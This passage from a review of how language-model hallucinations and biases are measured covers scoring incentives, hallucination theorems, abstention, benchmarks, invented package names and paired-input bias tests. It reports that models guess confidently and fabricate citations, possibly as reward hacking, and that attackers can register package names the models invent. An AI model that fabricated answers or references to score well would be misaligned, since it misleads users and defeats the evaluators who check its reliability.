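Developers use later training to remove such errors, and it has reduced them considerably. Kalai and colleagues explain the remaining ones by the way developers grade models. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, an abstention earns 0 and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points, where t is a threshold between 0 and 1. A model that is right with probability c can expect this score from answering:

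c − (1 − c) × t/(1 − t) = (c − t)/(1 − t)

Answering has a positive expected score only if the model's confidence c is greater than the threshold t. At a threshold of 0.75, a wrong answer loses 3 points. With 60% confidence, the expected score from answering is 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 points, so the model does better to abstain.

| Threshold t | Cost of a wrong answer | Expected score at 60% confidence | Better choice |
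|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.6 | Answer |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.2 | Answer |
| 0.75 | 3 | −0.6 | Abstain |
| 0.9 | 9 | −3.0 | Abstain |

The top row shows ordinary right-or-wrong grading. A wrong answer loses no points, so the expected score for answering is c, and any chance of being right beats abstaining. A model that knew nothing about notice periods and picked one, two or three months at random would score a third of a point on average, while "I don't know" would earn zero.

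Kalai and colleagues examined ten influential benchmarks, the standard tests developers use to compare models, and found that only one gave any credit for expressing uncertainty. Even that one, WildBench, may score "I don't know" lower than a fair answer with factual errors. Results for two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, show how scoring by accuracy alone can favor guessing. GPT-5-mini got 16.0% right and 20.8% wrong, and declined the rest. The older o4-mini got 20.6% right and 76.8% wrong. o4-mini ranks higher on accuracy, but if one point were deducted for each wrong answer, it would score −56 per 100 questions against −5 for GPT-5-mini.

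Their remedy is to print the scoring rule in the question, which they call an open rubric. They tested it on Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5, together with a simple precaution in which the model answers twice and abstains if its answers disagree. Under ordinary grading, the precaution lowered every model's score (Gemini 3 Pro's fell from 0.71 to 0.61) because it discarded some correct answers along with the wrong ones. With the rule printed in the question, the precaution raised the scores at every penalty they tried. At a penalty of zero, where abstaining made no sense, the model instead chose the better of its two answers.

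Telling a model about the penalty was not enough to make it cautious. When a wrong answer lost 3 or 9 points, all four models without the precaution scored below zero, so they would have done better by never answering. Kalai and colleagues also concede that real users rarely state a threshold; the tenant, for example, didn't tell the chatbot how much harm a wrong notice period would do.

### Is hallucination inevitable?

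*Hallucination is Inevitable* (Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli, 2024) proves that every language model hallucinates, whatever its design or training data. The proof uses diagonalization, a method from the mathematics of infinite sets. It lists all the models and all possible questions in order, then defines the true answer to question 1 as something other than model 1's answer, the true answer to question 2 as something other than model 2's answer, and so on. Every model is therefore wrong about at least one question. If the true answer to each question instead differs from the answers of all the models up to that point in the list, every model is wrong about infinitely many questions.

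Xu and colleagues make the strong assumptions that each question has exactly one correct answer, that any other answer is a hallucination, and that the model learns only from examples of questions with their answers. Most importantly, they choose the correct answers after the models are fixed, so that the models fail. Their proof shows that every model would be wrong under some possible set of truths, but it doesn't show that a model must be wrong about tenancy law. They do name real tasks that today's models fail, such as listing every string of a given length, where the work grows exponentially. They acknowledge that their result doesn't account for errors on problems within a model's abilities, and those are the errors most users meet.

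A model can avoid hallucinating by saying "I don't know" to every question. But once it answers a question outside its training data, someone can construct a set of truths in which that answer is wrong. The general theorem does not apply to a model that can look things up, because such a model gets information from outside its training examples.

Shi, Xi and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucination as a Computational Boundary*, extend the argument to models that choose their answers at random from a probability distribution. In their proof, a wrong answer need only have a probability above a tiny threshold, which shrinks as the number of possible answers grows. They also count a refusal as a failure when a paradoxical question has no correct answer. They then prove that a model with access to an "oracle" can avoid hallucination entirely, and present this as a theory of why search helps. But in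 the proof the oracle is correct by definition and the model copies its reply exactly. A web search can return an outdated page or another country's law, and a model can misread a correct page.

*On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) repeats the claim that any model, however large, will fail on some queries. In *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*, Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025) accept the mathematics but deny that it matters in practice. A model can fail on infinitely many questions that users are very unlikely to ask, such as all those longer than 100,000 words. Suzuki and colleagues prove that enough good training data, with a suitable training method, can bring the probability of a hallucination arbitrarily close to zero. Their proof shows what is possible in principle, and they assume away the gaps and mismatches in training data that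 produce Kalai and colleagues' singletons.

Another group of theorems concerns breadth, the range of valid things a model can produce. In this work, an algorithm sees examples from an unknown language and must keep producing new strings that belong to it. *Hallucination Rates in Language Generation* (2026) proves that for any error rate above zero, there are collections of languages on which no algorithm can achieve a lower rate, and on which allowing more errors would not increase breadth. *A Theory of Time-Sensitive Language Generation* (2026) concludes more generally that some hallucination makes breadth possible, and that the hallucination can shrink without disappearing. These algorithms must produce something at every step, so the results don't carry over directly to a chatbot that may decline to answer.

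OpenAI argues that hallucinations are not inevitable because models can abstain when uncertain. *Incentives or Ontology?* (2025) disputes this, arguing that a model never chooses between answering and abstaining because it only computes the next token, and that rewards can change only the style of what it generates. The paper describes the mechanism correctly, but its conclusion doesn't follow, because "I don't know" is also a sequence of tokens, and training or instructions can make it more likely. GPT-5-mini declined 63% of the SimpleQA questions, and in Kim and colleagues' experiment, adding a single sentence turned most confabulations into admissions of doubt.

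The theorems rule out a model that answers every question and is always right. A model can avoid hallucinating by declining to answer, but it may have to decline so often that few people would want to use it.

### The cost of abstaining

Yona and colleagues estimate how many correct answers a model discards when it abstains to reduce errors. A model that abstains selectively needs a confidence score that discriminates well between correct and wrong answers. To see what the published AUROC values of 0.70 to 0.85 mean in practice, they simulated 25,000 answers, 25% of them wrong. They gave correct answers higher confidence scores on average, with a large overlap, and adjusted the scores until calibration was nearly perfect. The AUROC was 0.71. The simulated model abstained whenever its score fell below a cut-off, which they raised until errors fell from 25% to 5%. By then the model had discarded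 52% of its correct answers.

| Per 100 questions | Answers everything | Abstains below the cut-off |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 75 | 36 |
| Wrong answers | 25 | 5 |
| Abstentions | 0 | 59 |

The 5% is a share of all questions, including those the model declined. Of the 41 answers users receive, 5 are wrong, or about 12%. The score distributions that Yona and colleagues specify imply that the simulated model would have to discard roughly 97% of its correct answers to bring errors down to 5% of the answers given. That figure depends heavily on how many wrong answers get very high scores, and a real model could do better or worse.

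With a better confidence score, the model would discard fewer correct answers. At an AUROC of 0.85 it would discard about 28% of its correct answers to reach the same 5%, and it would discard fewer than 5% of them only at an AUROC of 0.95 or more. Yona and colleagues know of no method that reaches that level on questions that need a lot of factual knowledge.

This complicates the argument from incentives, because a penalty for wrong answers determines when abstaining scores better than guessing but doesn't help the model distinguish its correct answers from its wrong ones. Yona and colleagues suspect that models may lack the information to do so, and cite an experiment in which models learned to report deliberate safety violations but not hallucinations. They mention the opposing view that a model's internal numbers encode whether a statement is true and that researchers need better ways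 to read them. They doubt this holds for the whole range of obscure facts, though nobody has proved it doesn't.

### Hedging that matches the model's uncertainty

Yona and colleagues propose that a model should give its best answer in words that convey how uncertain it is, which they call faithful uncertainty. This differs from a faithful explanation, since a model can report its uncertainty accurately without revealing anything about what caused the answer.

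Researchers have measured a model's internal confidence by asking the same question repeatedly and counting how many replies contradict the answer. If the tenant's chatbot says "one month" and 4 of 10 further replies disagree, its internal confidence is 0.6. The researchers then estimate how likely a reader would think the answer is to be correct, judging only by its wording. If "One month is enough" reads as 95% certain, the gap is 0.35 and the faithfulness score is 0.65. "Probably one month, but I'm not sure" might read as 60% certain, which matches the internal confidence and would score 1. When scores are averaged with equal weight for each confidence level, current models get between 0.5 and 0.7, where 0.5 means the wording has no connection with internal confidence.

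Hedging is attractive because the model doesn't have to withhold anything. Out of every 100 answers with 60% confidence, an abstaining model withholds 60 correct ones to avoid giving 40 wrong ones, whereas a hedging model gives all 100 with a warning. The 40 wrong answers remain wrong even with a warning, and they stop counting as hallucinations only under Yona and colleagues' narrower definition. The warning helps only if users act on it, which has to be tested in experiments on people.

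Hedging can't help when a model is consistently wrong. If the chatbot answers "one month" ten times out of ten and the law requires two, a flat statement is faithful to its internal state but false. Yona and colleagues call these errors "honest mistakes" and say that only more knowledge can remove them. Artifacts can also cause consistent errors. The tenant's chatbot prefers whichever option comes first, so it would tend to repeat its answer if asked again with the options in the same order, and the preference would look like confidence.

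Training a model on examples of suitable doubt is also difficult in practice, because the right amount of doubt depends on which questions that model can answer reliably, and this changes during training. The model may also learn a shortcut, such as hedging whenever a question mentions an obscure name. Yona and colleagues reply to the objection that users prefer decisive answers by arguing that a hedge can be confined to the doubtful date or line of code. They think the proposal is still needed when a model can search the web, because the model must determine when to search and whether to rely on a page that contradicts its training.

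### What theory leaves to measurement

Each of these results depends on a quantity that can't be derived mathematically. The singleton rate for tenancy law depends on training data that most developers keep private. Suzuki and colleagues' guarantee requires enough good data, and Yona and colleagues' simulation uses an AUROC from earlier experiments. Kalai and colleagues' lower bound applies to a model straight after pretraining, so finding the error rate of a finished product, with later training and web search, requires testing.

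The claim that rewards cause guessing also needs its own evidence. In *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, Naboulsi (2026) tested it by looking for invented references in answers to 900 questions about case law, science and medicine. The answers came from twelve versions of openly available models, saved at different stages of training. The fabrication rate rose from 4.8% in models that had only been pretrained to 56.7% in those trained further. Asking for citations made the later versions fabricate much more, but not the early ones, a difference of 48 percentage points. Asking for a longer answer had a smaller effect, so length alone doesn't explain the result.

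Naboulsi also trained a simple program to score answers by the surface features of their citations, without checking whether the sources existed. It scored the later versions' output higher 86% of the time, mainly because that output contained more citations. A human grader who doesn't look up references could easily make the same mistake.

But one prediction, which Naboulsi registered before running any model, failed. If rewards were the cause, later training should have increased fabrication most where the temptation to fabricate was greatest. It didn't, even with three more model versions in the analysis. The models may simply have been following instructions to supply citations. Naboulsi's verdict on whether rewards are the cause is "possibly, but not proven". Settling the question would take an experiment that changes the reward during training, which this one did not do.

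## Tests against known answers: how often models are wrong

The most direct way to find out how often a model is wrong is to give it a benchmark of questions with known answers and count the mistakes. The error rate depends heavily on the benchmark's questions, whether the model may decline to answer, and what total the mistakes are divided by.

### How a factual benchmark works

Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, runs a benchmark of factual knowledge called AA-Omniscience. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes the first version, which had 6,000 questions on 42 topics in business, health, law, software, science and the humanities. A program based on GPT-5 wrote the questions from official documents and other authoritative sources, then removed or rewrote any that were too easy or ambiguous. For example, "Which case addressed remoteness of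 damage in contract law?" could have several answers, so the program specified a Privy Council case from 2020.

The tested model answers without documents or web search. It is instructed to give only the answer, and told that admitting ignorance is better than getting the answer wrong. A second model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, compares each reply with the reference answer and gives it one of four grades. For example, one question is about the heating value of coal coke, to one decimal place, and the reference answer is 24.8. A reply of "24.8" is correct, "25" is partially correct, "28.0" is incorrect, and "I'm not certain" counts as not attempted.

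These grades leave little room for a hedged guess. In one of the sample cases Jackson and colleagues give the grader, a reply that admits ignorance but suggests two names, one of them right, counts as not attempted. It gets no credit, although Yona and colleagues want models to give this kind of answer.

Artificial Analysis changed the questions in October 2026. Version 1.1 drops those that were public or had become too easy, adds new ones and revises those that were ambiguous or wrong (Artificial Analysis, 2026). It has 3,000 questions (Artificial Analysis, *Intelligence Benchmarking*). The company keeps them private, which makes it harder for developers to train models on them.

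### What the hallucination rate measures

The benchmark produces three scores. If c is the number of correct answers, p partially correct, i incorrect and a abstentions, then

accuracy = c / (c + p + i + a)

hallucination rate = i / (p + i + a)

net score = 100 × (c − i) / (c + p + i + a)

The hallucination rate measures how often a model gives a wrong answer when it doesn't give the right one. The formula leaves correct answers out of the total, so the rate is not the share of all answers that are wrong.

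Suppose a model has 68% accuracy and a 70% hallucination rate. Out of 100 questions, it answers 68 correctly. Of the other 32, it answers 70%, or about 22, wrongly and abstains on about 10 (ignoring partially correct answers). A user therefore sees about 90 answers, of which roughly one in four is wrong, which is still a lot but far less than 70%.

A low hallucination rate can be just as misleading. When the benchmark launched in 2025, Claude 4.5 Haiku had the lowest rate of any model, 26%, but its accuracy was only 16%. Out of every 100 questions, it failed to answer 84 correctly and gave wrong answers to 26% of those. That is about 22 wrong answers, as many as the model with the 70% rate gave and more than Haiku's 16 right answers.

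The net score adds one point for each correct answer and subtracts one for each wrong answer, which removes the reward for guessing that Kalai and colleagues criticise. Only three of the 36 models that Jackson and colleagues tested scored above zero, and the best of them, Claude 4.1 Opus, scored 4.8. A model that refused every question would have scored 0 and ranked fourth.

### Answering nearly everything or often abstaining

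The top net score on Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* is now 54, even though this version no longer includes the questions that had become too easy. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon has that score, with a hallucination rate of 11%. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 has a net score of 46 and the highest accuracy on the page, 68%. The other figures in this table are calculated from these four and rounded.

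| Per 100 questions | Claude Fable 5.1 | Gemini 4 Carbon |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 68 | 59 |
| Wrong | 22 | 5 |
| Abstained or partially correct | 10 | 37 |
| Wrong answers as a share of right and wrong ones | 24% | 7% |
| Score if a wrong answer costs 1 point | 46 | 54 |
| Score if a wrong answer costs 3 points | 2 | 45 |

Fable 5.1 gets more answers right, but Carbon's answers are much safer to believe. Fable 5.1 scores higher if wrong answers aren't penalized. The two tie when each wrong answer loses slightly more than half a point, and Carbon leads when the penalty is larger. A lawyer who looks up every citation anyway might reasonably prefer Fable 5.1 for its nine extra correct answers. The tenant, who would act on the answer without checking it, would do better with Carbon. But few people could choose Carbon when it came out. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026)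 notes that Google was offering it only to selected users in late October.

Newer models still guess. In November, Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) ranked GPT-6.2 Astra second to Claude Fable 5.2 in accuracy. It reported hallucination rates of 59% for Astra and 55% for the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol. Readers would need the accuracy figures to convert these rates into the share of answers that are wrong.

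These percentages don't measure how often chatbots are wrong in everyday use. The questions are meant to be so hard that only an expert would know the answer, and unlike many chat services, the models can't search the web. Jackson and colleagues also acknowledge that the first version was all in English and relied heavily on American and British sources. Its rankings varied by subject, and models from three companies each led in at least one of the six fields. Audits of public chatbots come closer to what users experience.

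### Invented software packages

Programmers usually rely on ready-made packages of code, which they install from public registries, mainly PyPI for Python and npm for JavaScript. Language models sometimes recommend packages that don't exist. An attacker can register the invented name and fill the package with malicious code, which then runs on the computer of anyone who follows the model's advice. Researchers can easily check for these errors because a registry is a nearly complete list of the packages that exist.

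Spracklen and colleagues tested 16 models from 2023 and 2024. On average, the commercial models invented 5.2% of the packages they mentioned, and the open ones 21.7%. Churilov (2026), in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, gave the same programming questions to five newer models in April 2026 and collected 199,840 responses. Their rates ranged from 3.63% to 5.02%. DeepSeek V3.2, the only open model, had a rate of 4.80%, so for this model at least, the large gap between open and commercial models had disappeared. The best commercial models had hardly improved, since GPT-4 Turbo had a rate of 3.59% in the earlier study.

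The ranking depends on how refusals are treated. Churilov counts a response as a refusal if the model declined or returned no usable code.

| Model | Invented share of package mentions | Refusals | Responses with an invented package |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3.63% | 1.27% | 2.34% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4.09% | 18.77% | 2.75% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.77% | 8.11% | 3.39% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 4.80% | 1.97% | 2.66% |
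| GPT-5.4-mini | 5.02% | 31.51% | 2.15% |

Of the five models, GPT-5.4-mini has the highest rate of invented packages per package mention but the lowest per response, although its per-response lead over Claude Haiku 4.5 is not statistically significant. It refused nearly a third of the requests, and a refusal can't contain an invented package. When it did answer, about 3.1% of its responses contained one, compared with 2.4% for Haiku, so a programmer who wants working code would prefer Haiku. GPT-5.4-mini ran at its lowest reasoning setting to save money, which may have affected both its refusals and its errors.

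All five models invented the same 104 package names at some point. These are a small share of the 2,282 different names the models invented, but they account for about 42% of all mentions of invented names. A second model asked whether a package exists may therefore wrongly confirm that it does. More than half of the 104 are one character away from the name of a real package, so they also look right to a person. Only about 1% of the invented names became real packages within six months, but at least one of those packages contained malware.

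Even here, mistakes in the answer key inflated the measured error rates. Earlier versions of Churilov's paper reported rates about a quarter higher, partly because they used outdated package lists. They also counted some correct code as wrong, because the name a programmer types in Python code can differ from the name of the package that supplies it. *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (2025) found the same problem in older benchmarks on which models had almost perfect scores. In most of them, the majority of apparent model errors came from wrong reference answers or bad questions. After the researchers cleaned the benchmarks, almost every model still made some genuine mistakes on almost every one.

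### Easy questions asked more than once

Most benchmarks ask a model each question once, or average over several attempts. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models get easy questions right every time. Its 544 questions, which include text and pictures, need no expert knowledge. For example, one question is how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in families of four close variants, and each family is built from a question that at least one of five leading models got wrong at least once in four tries.

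The best five of the 18 models tested answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. A stricter score counts a success only when all four attempts within a family are right. On that score, the same five models averaged 85.8%, ranging from 80.5% to 92.4%. Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of all wrong answers, and letting the models reason for longer helped much less with pictures than with text.

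Repetition alone would produce most of the drop from about 97% to 86%. If each attempt had an independent 97% chance of success, all four would succeed 0.97⁴ of the time, or about 89%. The drop is still informative, because the stricter score would have stayed at 97% if the models had always failed the same 3% of families and solved the rest. All five models solved every family at least once in four attempts, so their errors were occasional failures on tasks they could do. At the other extreme, one model solved nearly every family at least once but only about 19% of them consistently.

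The error rates are probably higher than on easy questions in general, because Kelly and colleagues started from questions that had already caused a failure. The gap between the two scores matters most to users who need many correct answers in a row, such as a company that processes thousands of forms with a model without checking them.

Two models with similar average scores can also differ in consistency. *Language models can notice an impossible engineering problem* (2026) compared GPT-6 Astra with GPT-6 Sol on 25 solvable engineering problems. The difference between their first-run scores was not statistically significant, but Astra solved every problem in all three runs, while Sol did so for only 16.

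### From an average to a single answer

A benchmark average can help a user choose a model and decide how much to check its answers. If 7% of a model's answers to hard questions are wrong and the errors are independent, a report that relies on ten such answers has about a 52% chance of containing at least one error. If 24% are wrong, the chance is about 94%.

The average is the same for every answer, so it can't help the user find the error. It may also be far off for the user's question, which could be much easier or harder than those in the benchmark. For example, a model would probably be more likely to answer the tenant's question about notice periods correctly if the tenant lived in a large country with a lot of legal text online than in a small country with little.

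A model's average score can be stable even when its individual answers are not. Jackson and colleagues score each model on a single run because the net score barely changed when they repeated the test ten times on a sample of models. But if a model had a 68% chance of being right on each of 3,000 questions, independently for each question and run, many individual answers would switch between right and wrong while the average would typically move by less than one percentage point.

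One remedy is to ask the question again in different words and see whether the answer changes. *Revealing what benchmark scores hide* (2026) asked four older models each question in seven equivalent wordings, five times per wording. On a set of questions about common misconceptions, two answers from the small model Qwen-3 8B differed in correctness 6.6% of the time when the wording stayed the same and 17.2% of the time when it changed. Rewording had a larger effect than repetition in 11 of the 12 combinations of model and question set.

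Asking again exposes only the errors that vary, though. *When Does Confidence Reveal Problem Difficulty?* (2026) includes cases in which a model answered altered versions of a problem consistently but wrongly. *EarthRecord* (2026) allows a rough estimate of how common persistent errors are for a current model on one specialised task. It put 226 questions about changes in satellite images to Claude Opus 5.5 three times each. The model was right all three times on 193 questions, right once or twice on 13, and wrong every time on 20. Of its 76 wrong answers, 60 (about four in five) were on questions it never got right, so two more attempts wouldn't have produced the correct answer.

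## Tests that change the input: finding biases and artifacts

Researchers look for biases and artifacts by changing or removing part of the input and seeing what happens to the output. They do this because asking a model the same question again can't expose a fault that affects every answer in the same way, such as a preference for the first option on a list.

### Classifiers that never saw half the problem

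Much of the early evidence comes from natural language inference, a task in which a model reads two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis. The model must decide whether, given the premise, the hypothesis is definitely true ("entailment"), definitely false ("contradiction") or possibly true ("neutral"). Online workers wrote the hypotheses for SNLI, a large dataset for this task. Each worker received a premise and was asked to write one hypothesis of each kind.

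In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) trained a simple classifier on the hypotheses alone. Nobody can reliably tell whether one sentence contradicts another without seeing both, so the classifier should have scored little better than 34%, the accuracy of always choosing the most common label. It scored 67%. On MultiNLI, a later dataset with more varied text, it scored about 53%, against a baseline of 35%.

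The workers' wording gave clues to the correct label. To contradict a premise quickly, many added a negation, so words like "nobody" and "no" became signs of contradiction. To write something that had to be true, they replaced "dog" with "animal" or an exact number with "at least". For neutral sentences, they often added a purpose or a reason, which made those sentences longer. The instructions probably encouraged some of this. The sample premise described two dogs running through a field, and the entailed sentence was "There are animals outdoors". Both "animal" and "outdoors" were among the five words most strongly associated with entailment.

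Programs that saw both sentences learned the same clues. Gururangan and colleagues split the SNLI test questions by whether the hypothesis-only classifier got them right. The best of three leading programs scored 93% on the questions the classifier got right and 73% on those it got wrong.

Such artifacts are hard to remove. If the creators deleted every contradiction containing "no", the word would become a sign of the other two labels. Artifacts are also hard to see, because each question is correct on its own and the pattern appears only in counts over the whole dataset.

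Language models leave similar clues when they write the sentences. *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024) reports that classifiers can predict the labels without the premise. A classifier trained on one model's sentences does much better on other models' sentences than on human ones, so the models may write in similar ways. The old clues still work. In *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* (2026), a hypothesis-only model treats "not", "nobody", "no" and "never" as the main signs of contradiction.

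### Highlighting words and tracing training examples

Counting words in a dataset shows which shortcuts are available, but not which ones a particular model uses. Researchers have tried to identify those with feature attribution, which scores each part of the input by its contribution to the output, and with influence functions, which score the training examples.

*Explaining Black Box Predictions and Unveiling Data Artifacts through Influence Functions* (Han, Wallace and Tsvetkov, 2020) describes a common form of feature attribution for text. The model represents each word as a list of numbers. For each number, the method calculates how fast the model's confidence in its answer would change as the number increased, and multiplies this rate by the number. The sum of these products is the word's score. In an invented example with two numbers per word, "nobody" is represented by 2 and −1, and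 the rates are 0.3 and 0.1, so its score is 2 × 0.3 − 1 × 0.1 = 0.5. Words with positive scores support the answer, and words with negative scores count against it. Software usually displays the scores as colored highlighting.

*ExSum* (2022) points out that if a model relies on "not" as a sign of contradiction, the word's score should be abnormally high. But a high score in one sentence doesn't establish that the model relies on this shortcut, because the claim is about many inputs. Someone has to check whether "not" also gets a high score in other sentences.

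With influence functions, the ideal test would be to remove one training example, retrain the model, see how its confidence in a given prediction changes, and repeat this for every example. That would take far too long, so the method estimates the result from the finished model in two steps:

1. Estimate how the model's internal numbers would shift if one training example counted slightly more.
2. Calculate how that shift would change the model's confidence in the prediction.

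A training example has positive influence on a prediction if removing it would make the model less confident in that prediction. Han and colleagues checked the estimates on BERT, an early language model, trained on 10,000 inference examples. They removed the 10% of examples with the most positive estimated influence on a prediction and retrained the model. Its confidence in the prediction fell by 11.6% on average, whereas removing a random 10% made almost no difference.

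In one case, Han and colleagues' model correctly judged that "The manager was encouraged by the secretary" entails "The secretary encouraged the manager". In the four training examples that most supported this judgement, the hypothesis largely reused the words of the premise, so the model may have relied on shared words rather than on who encouraged whom. Highlighting single words would not make this clear, because the shortcut is a relation between two sentences. Highlighting words and finding influential training examples gave consistent explanations when the model judged whether film reviews were positive, a task where single words matter a lot, but not when it judged whether one sentence entails another.

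Both methods need access to the model's internals, which users of commercial chatbots don't have. Influence functions are also slow. Ranking 10,000 training examples for one prediction took about ten minutes on one graphics card, and current models train on trillions of tokens.

### When people don't know what to look for

Explanations can help people notice that a model relies on a shortcut. *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016), which introduced the popular attribution method LIME, describes an image classifier deliberately trained on 20 pictures in which every wolf had snow in the background and no husky did. When participants saw only the classifier's predictions, more than a third trusted it, and slightly under half suspected that it relied on the snow. After they saw which parts of the pictures had influenced the predictions, far fewer trusted it.

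Later experiments were less encouraging. In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) asked 54 people to act as quality testers for a company selling animal classifiers. One classifier relied on the image background, and the highlighting showed this. Most participants noticed that the highlighting wasn't where they expected, but they didn't firmly reject the classifier, and some still recommended selling it.

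Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, tested whether explanations reveal a fault when people don't know which fault to look for. They studied image classifiers, not language models. The researchers added a text tag, a pattern of stripes or a background blur to the training images for one category, so that the classifier learned to identify the category by that feature. For example, they put a hospital's tag on hand X-rays of children who had not reached puberty. To confirm the fault, they added the tag to other X-rays and counted how often the prediction switched to "pre-puberty". They called a classifier faulty only if this happened more than 85% of the time.

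The researchers recruited 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model before, and showed them dog-breed classifiers. Participants saw either the predictions alone or one of three kinds of explanation: highlighted parts of the image, scores for how much the prediction depended on named concepts (such as a tag), or the most influential training images. The researchers warned only one of two groups about possible planted signals. Everyone rated how likely they were to recommend the classifier, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely").

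| Median rating of a faulty classifier | Not warned | Warned |
|---|---|---|
| Predictions only | 4 | 4 |
| Highlighted image | 3 | 3 |
| Concept scores | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 |

Without a warning, participants did not detect the fault, whichever explanation method they used. The explanations made them more hesitant, but a median rating of 3 is not a rejection, and people who saw influential training images gave sound classifiers the same median rating. With a warning, only participants who saw concept scores rejected the faulty classifier, and the software can score only concepts that someone has already named.

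In separate measurements without participants, the methods often highlighted the tag even when the classifier didn't rely on it, which could lead a user to reject a sound model. The methods also performed poorly on the blur, even when the researchers tested for it directly.

Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021) ran the closest equivalent test for text in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*. They planted word shortcuts in text classifiers, including BERT, and checked whether attribution methods ranked those words highest. Some of the most popular settings for these methods did poorly even on simple shortcuts, while a method that others had dismissed as too simplistic worked remarkably well on BERT. They didn't test people, so the study doesn't show whether readers would have understood the highlighting. But the results mean that a user would need to know which method suits the model before trusting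 the highlighting.

### Changing one attribute at a time

Adebayo and colleagues confirmed their planted faults by adding the tag and checking whether the prediction changed. This approach needs no access to a model's internals, so it can be used on commercial chatbots. In a paired-input test, researchers take a realistic input, change only one attribute and compare the two outputs. If the decision changes, the pair has "flipped", and the flip rate is the share of pairs that flip.

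Medical researchers use such tests on triage, the decision about how urgently an emergency patient needs care. *Counterfactual Auditing of Bias in Open-Source Large Language Models for Clinical Triage* (2026) adds a single phrase about the patient's background to a case and instructs the model to ignore such details. *EQUITRIAGE* (2026) swaps the patient's gender and first name but keeps the symptoms, vital signs and medical history. Because the swap changes both gender and name, the paper also includes a control that replaces a name with another from the same gender and racial group, such as "Keisha" with "Aaliyah".

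A flip rate alone doesn't show which group benefits, so researchers count the flips in each direction. In this invented example, a model judges 2,500 loan applications twice, once with a sentence saying the applicant belongs to a minority religion and once with a majority one.

| | Majority version approved | Majority version rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Minority version approved | 1,300 | 200 |
| Minority version rejected | 107 | 893 |

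The model approves 1,500 minority versions (60.0%) and 1,407 majority versions (56.3%), a difference of 3.7 percentage points. The decision is the same for both versions in 2,193 pairs, which provide no evidence of a difference. In the other 307 pairs, the model approves only the minority version in 200 and only the majority version in 107.

McNemar's test asks how likely such a lopsided split would be if each flip were equally likely to go either way, like the toss of a coin. On average, 307 tosses give 153.5 heads, with a standard deviation of about 8.8, so 200 is more than five standard deviations too many. The test statistic, for counts b and c, is

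(b − c)² / (b + c) = (200 − 107)² / 307 ≈ 28.2

If there were no real difference, this statistic would exceed 3.84 only 5% of the time and 28.2 less than once in a million. If the split had been 154 to 153, the flip rate would have been the same, but the statistic would have been almost zero. That would mean the model was unstable but didn't favor either religion.

### The attribute or the edit?

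Any edit to a prompt can change a model's answer. *When Names Change Verdicts* (2026) finds that about 5% of decisions flip between two versions of a prompt that differ only in punctuation or a single synonym, even with the randomness setting close to zero.

Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) argue in *Compared to What?* that this undermines many published findings of bias. They gave 919 medical exam questions about patients to the model DeepSeek-R1. Swapping the patient's gender changed the answer in 14.9% of cases, but paraphrasing one sentence and leaving the gender alone changed it in 14.1%. The difference was not statistically significant, so the 14.9% is not strong evidence of gender bias.

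Changing an attribute also changes the words, so Yang and colleagues compare each edit with a harmless paraphrase that changes about the same share of the text. They match the shares because larger paraphrases cause more flips. For one question about whether a patient could manage at home, the flip rate rose from 6% to 14% as the paraphrased share grew from 5% to 60%.

An earlier study concluded that models are sensitive to patients' gender and writing style, but only 5 of 120 tests remained significant when the effects were compared with those of paraphrases. All five tested exaggerated, expressive language on the smaller of the two models, and none tested gender. Removing the randomness from the model's output would not have been enough to avoid this problem, because 12 of the 14 effects that exceeded the model's own random variation disappeared in the comparison with paraphrases.

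Counting flips in each direction helps because random instability should roughly cancel out. But a particular wording could still push decisions one way for reasons unrelated to the attribute. When Yang and colleagues repeated a study of race and pain treatment, harmless edits produced effects matching four of its five significant demographic effects.

Their method can still find real biases. They gave biographies of professors and nurses to two versions of Alibaba's Qwen3 model and asked for each person's profession. Changing a biography from male to female lowered the odds the models gave to "professor" by about 40%. This rarely changed the answer, because the models were usually very sure, so counting only changed answers would have made them look almost unbiased. The paraphrase comparison can be too strict, since a paraphrase of a medical case may alter its meaning slightly. A bias that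 the test doesn't detect may therefore be real but too small to distinguish from the effect of rewording.

### An automated search for unmentioned biases

All these tests start with a person who suspects a particular attribute. Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, automated that step. They looked for unverbalized biases, which change a model's decisions but don't appear among the reasons in its chain of thought. Their pipeline works as follows:

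1. Software sorts the inputs for a task, such as loan applications, into 10 groups of similar cases and picks 3 from each.
2. A language model reads these 30 inputs and suggests attributes that might sway a decision. It doesn't see any of the decisions.
3. Another model writes two versions of each input, one that adds or strengthens the attribute and one that removes or reverses it.
4. A third model checks a sample of the pairs and drops the attribute if too many of them differ in some other important way.
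5. The model under test makes its ordinary decisions, and the pipeline drops any attribute that it cites as a reason in more than 30% of them.
6. The model then decides on both versions of each input. The pipeline applies McNemar's test and again drops the attribute if the model cites it in more than 30% of the responses to flipped pairs.

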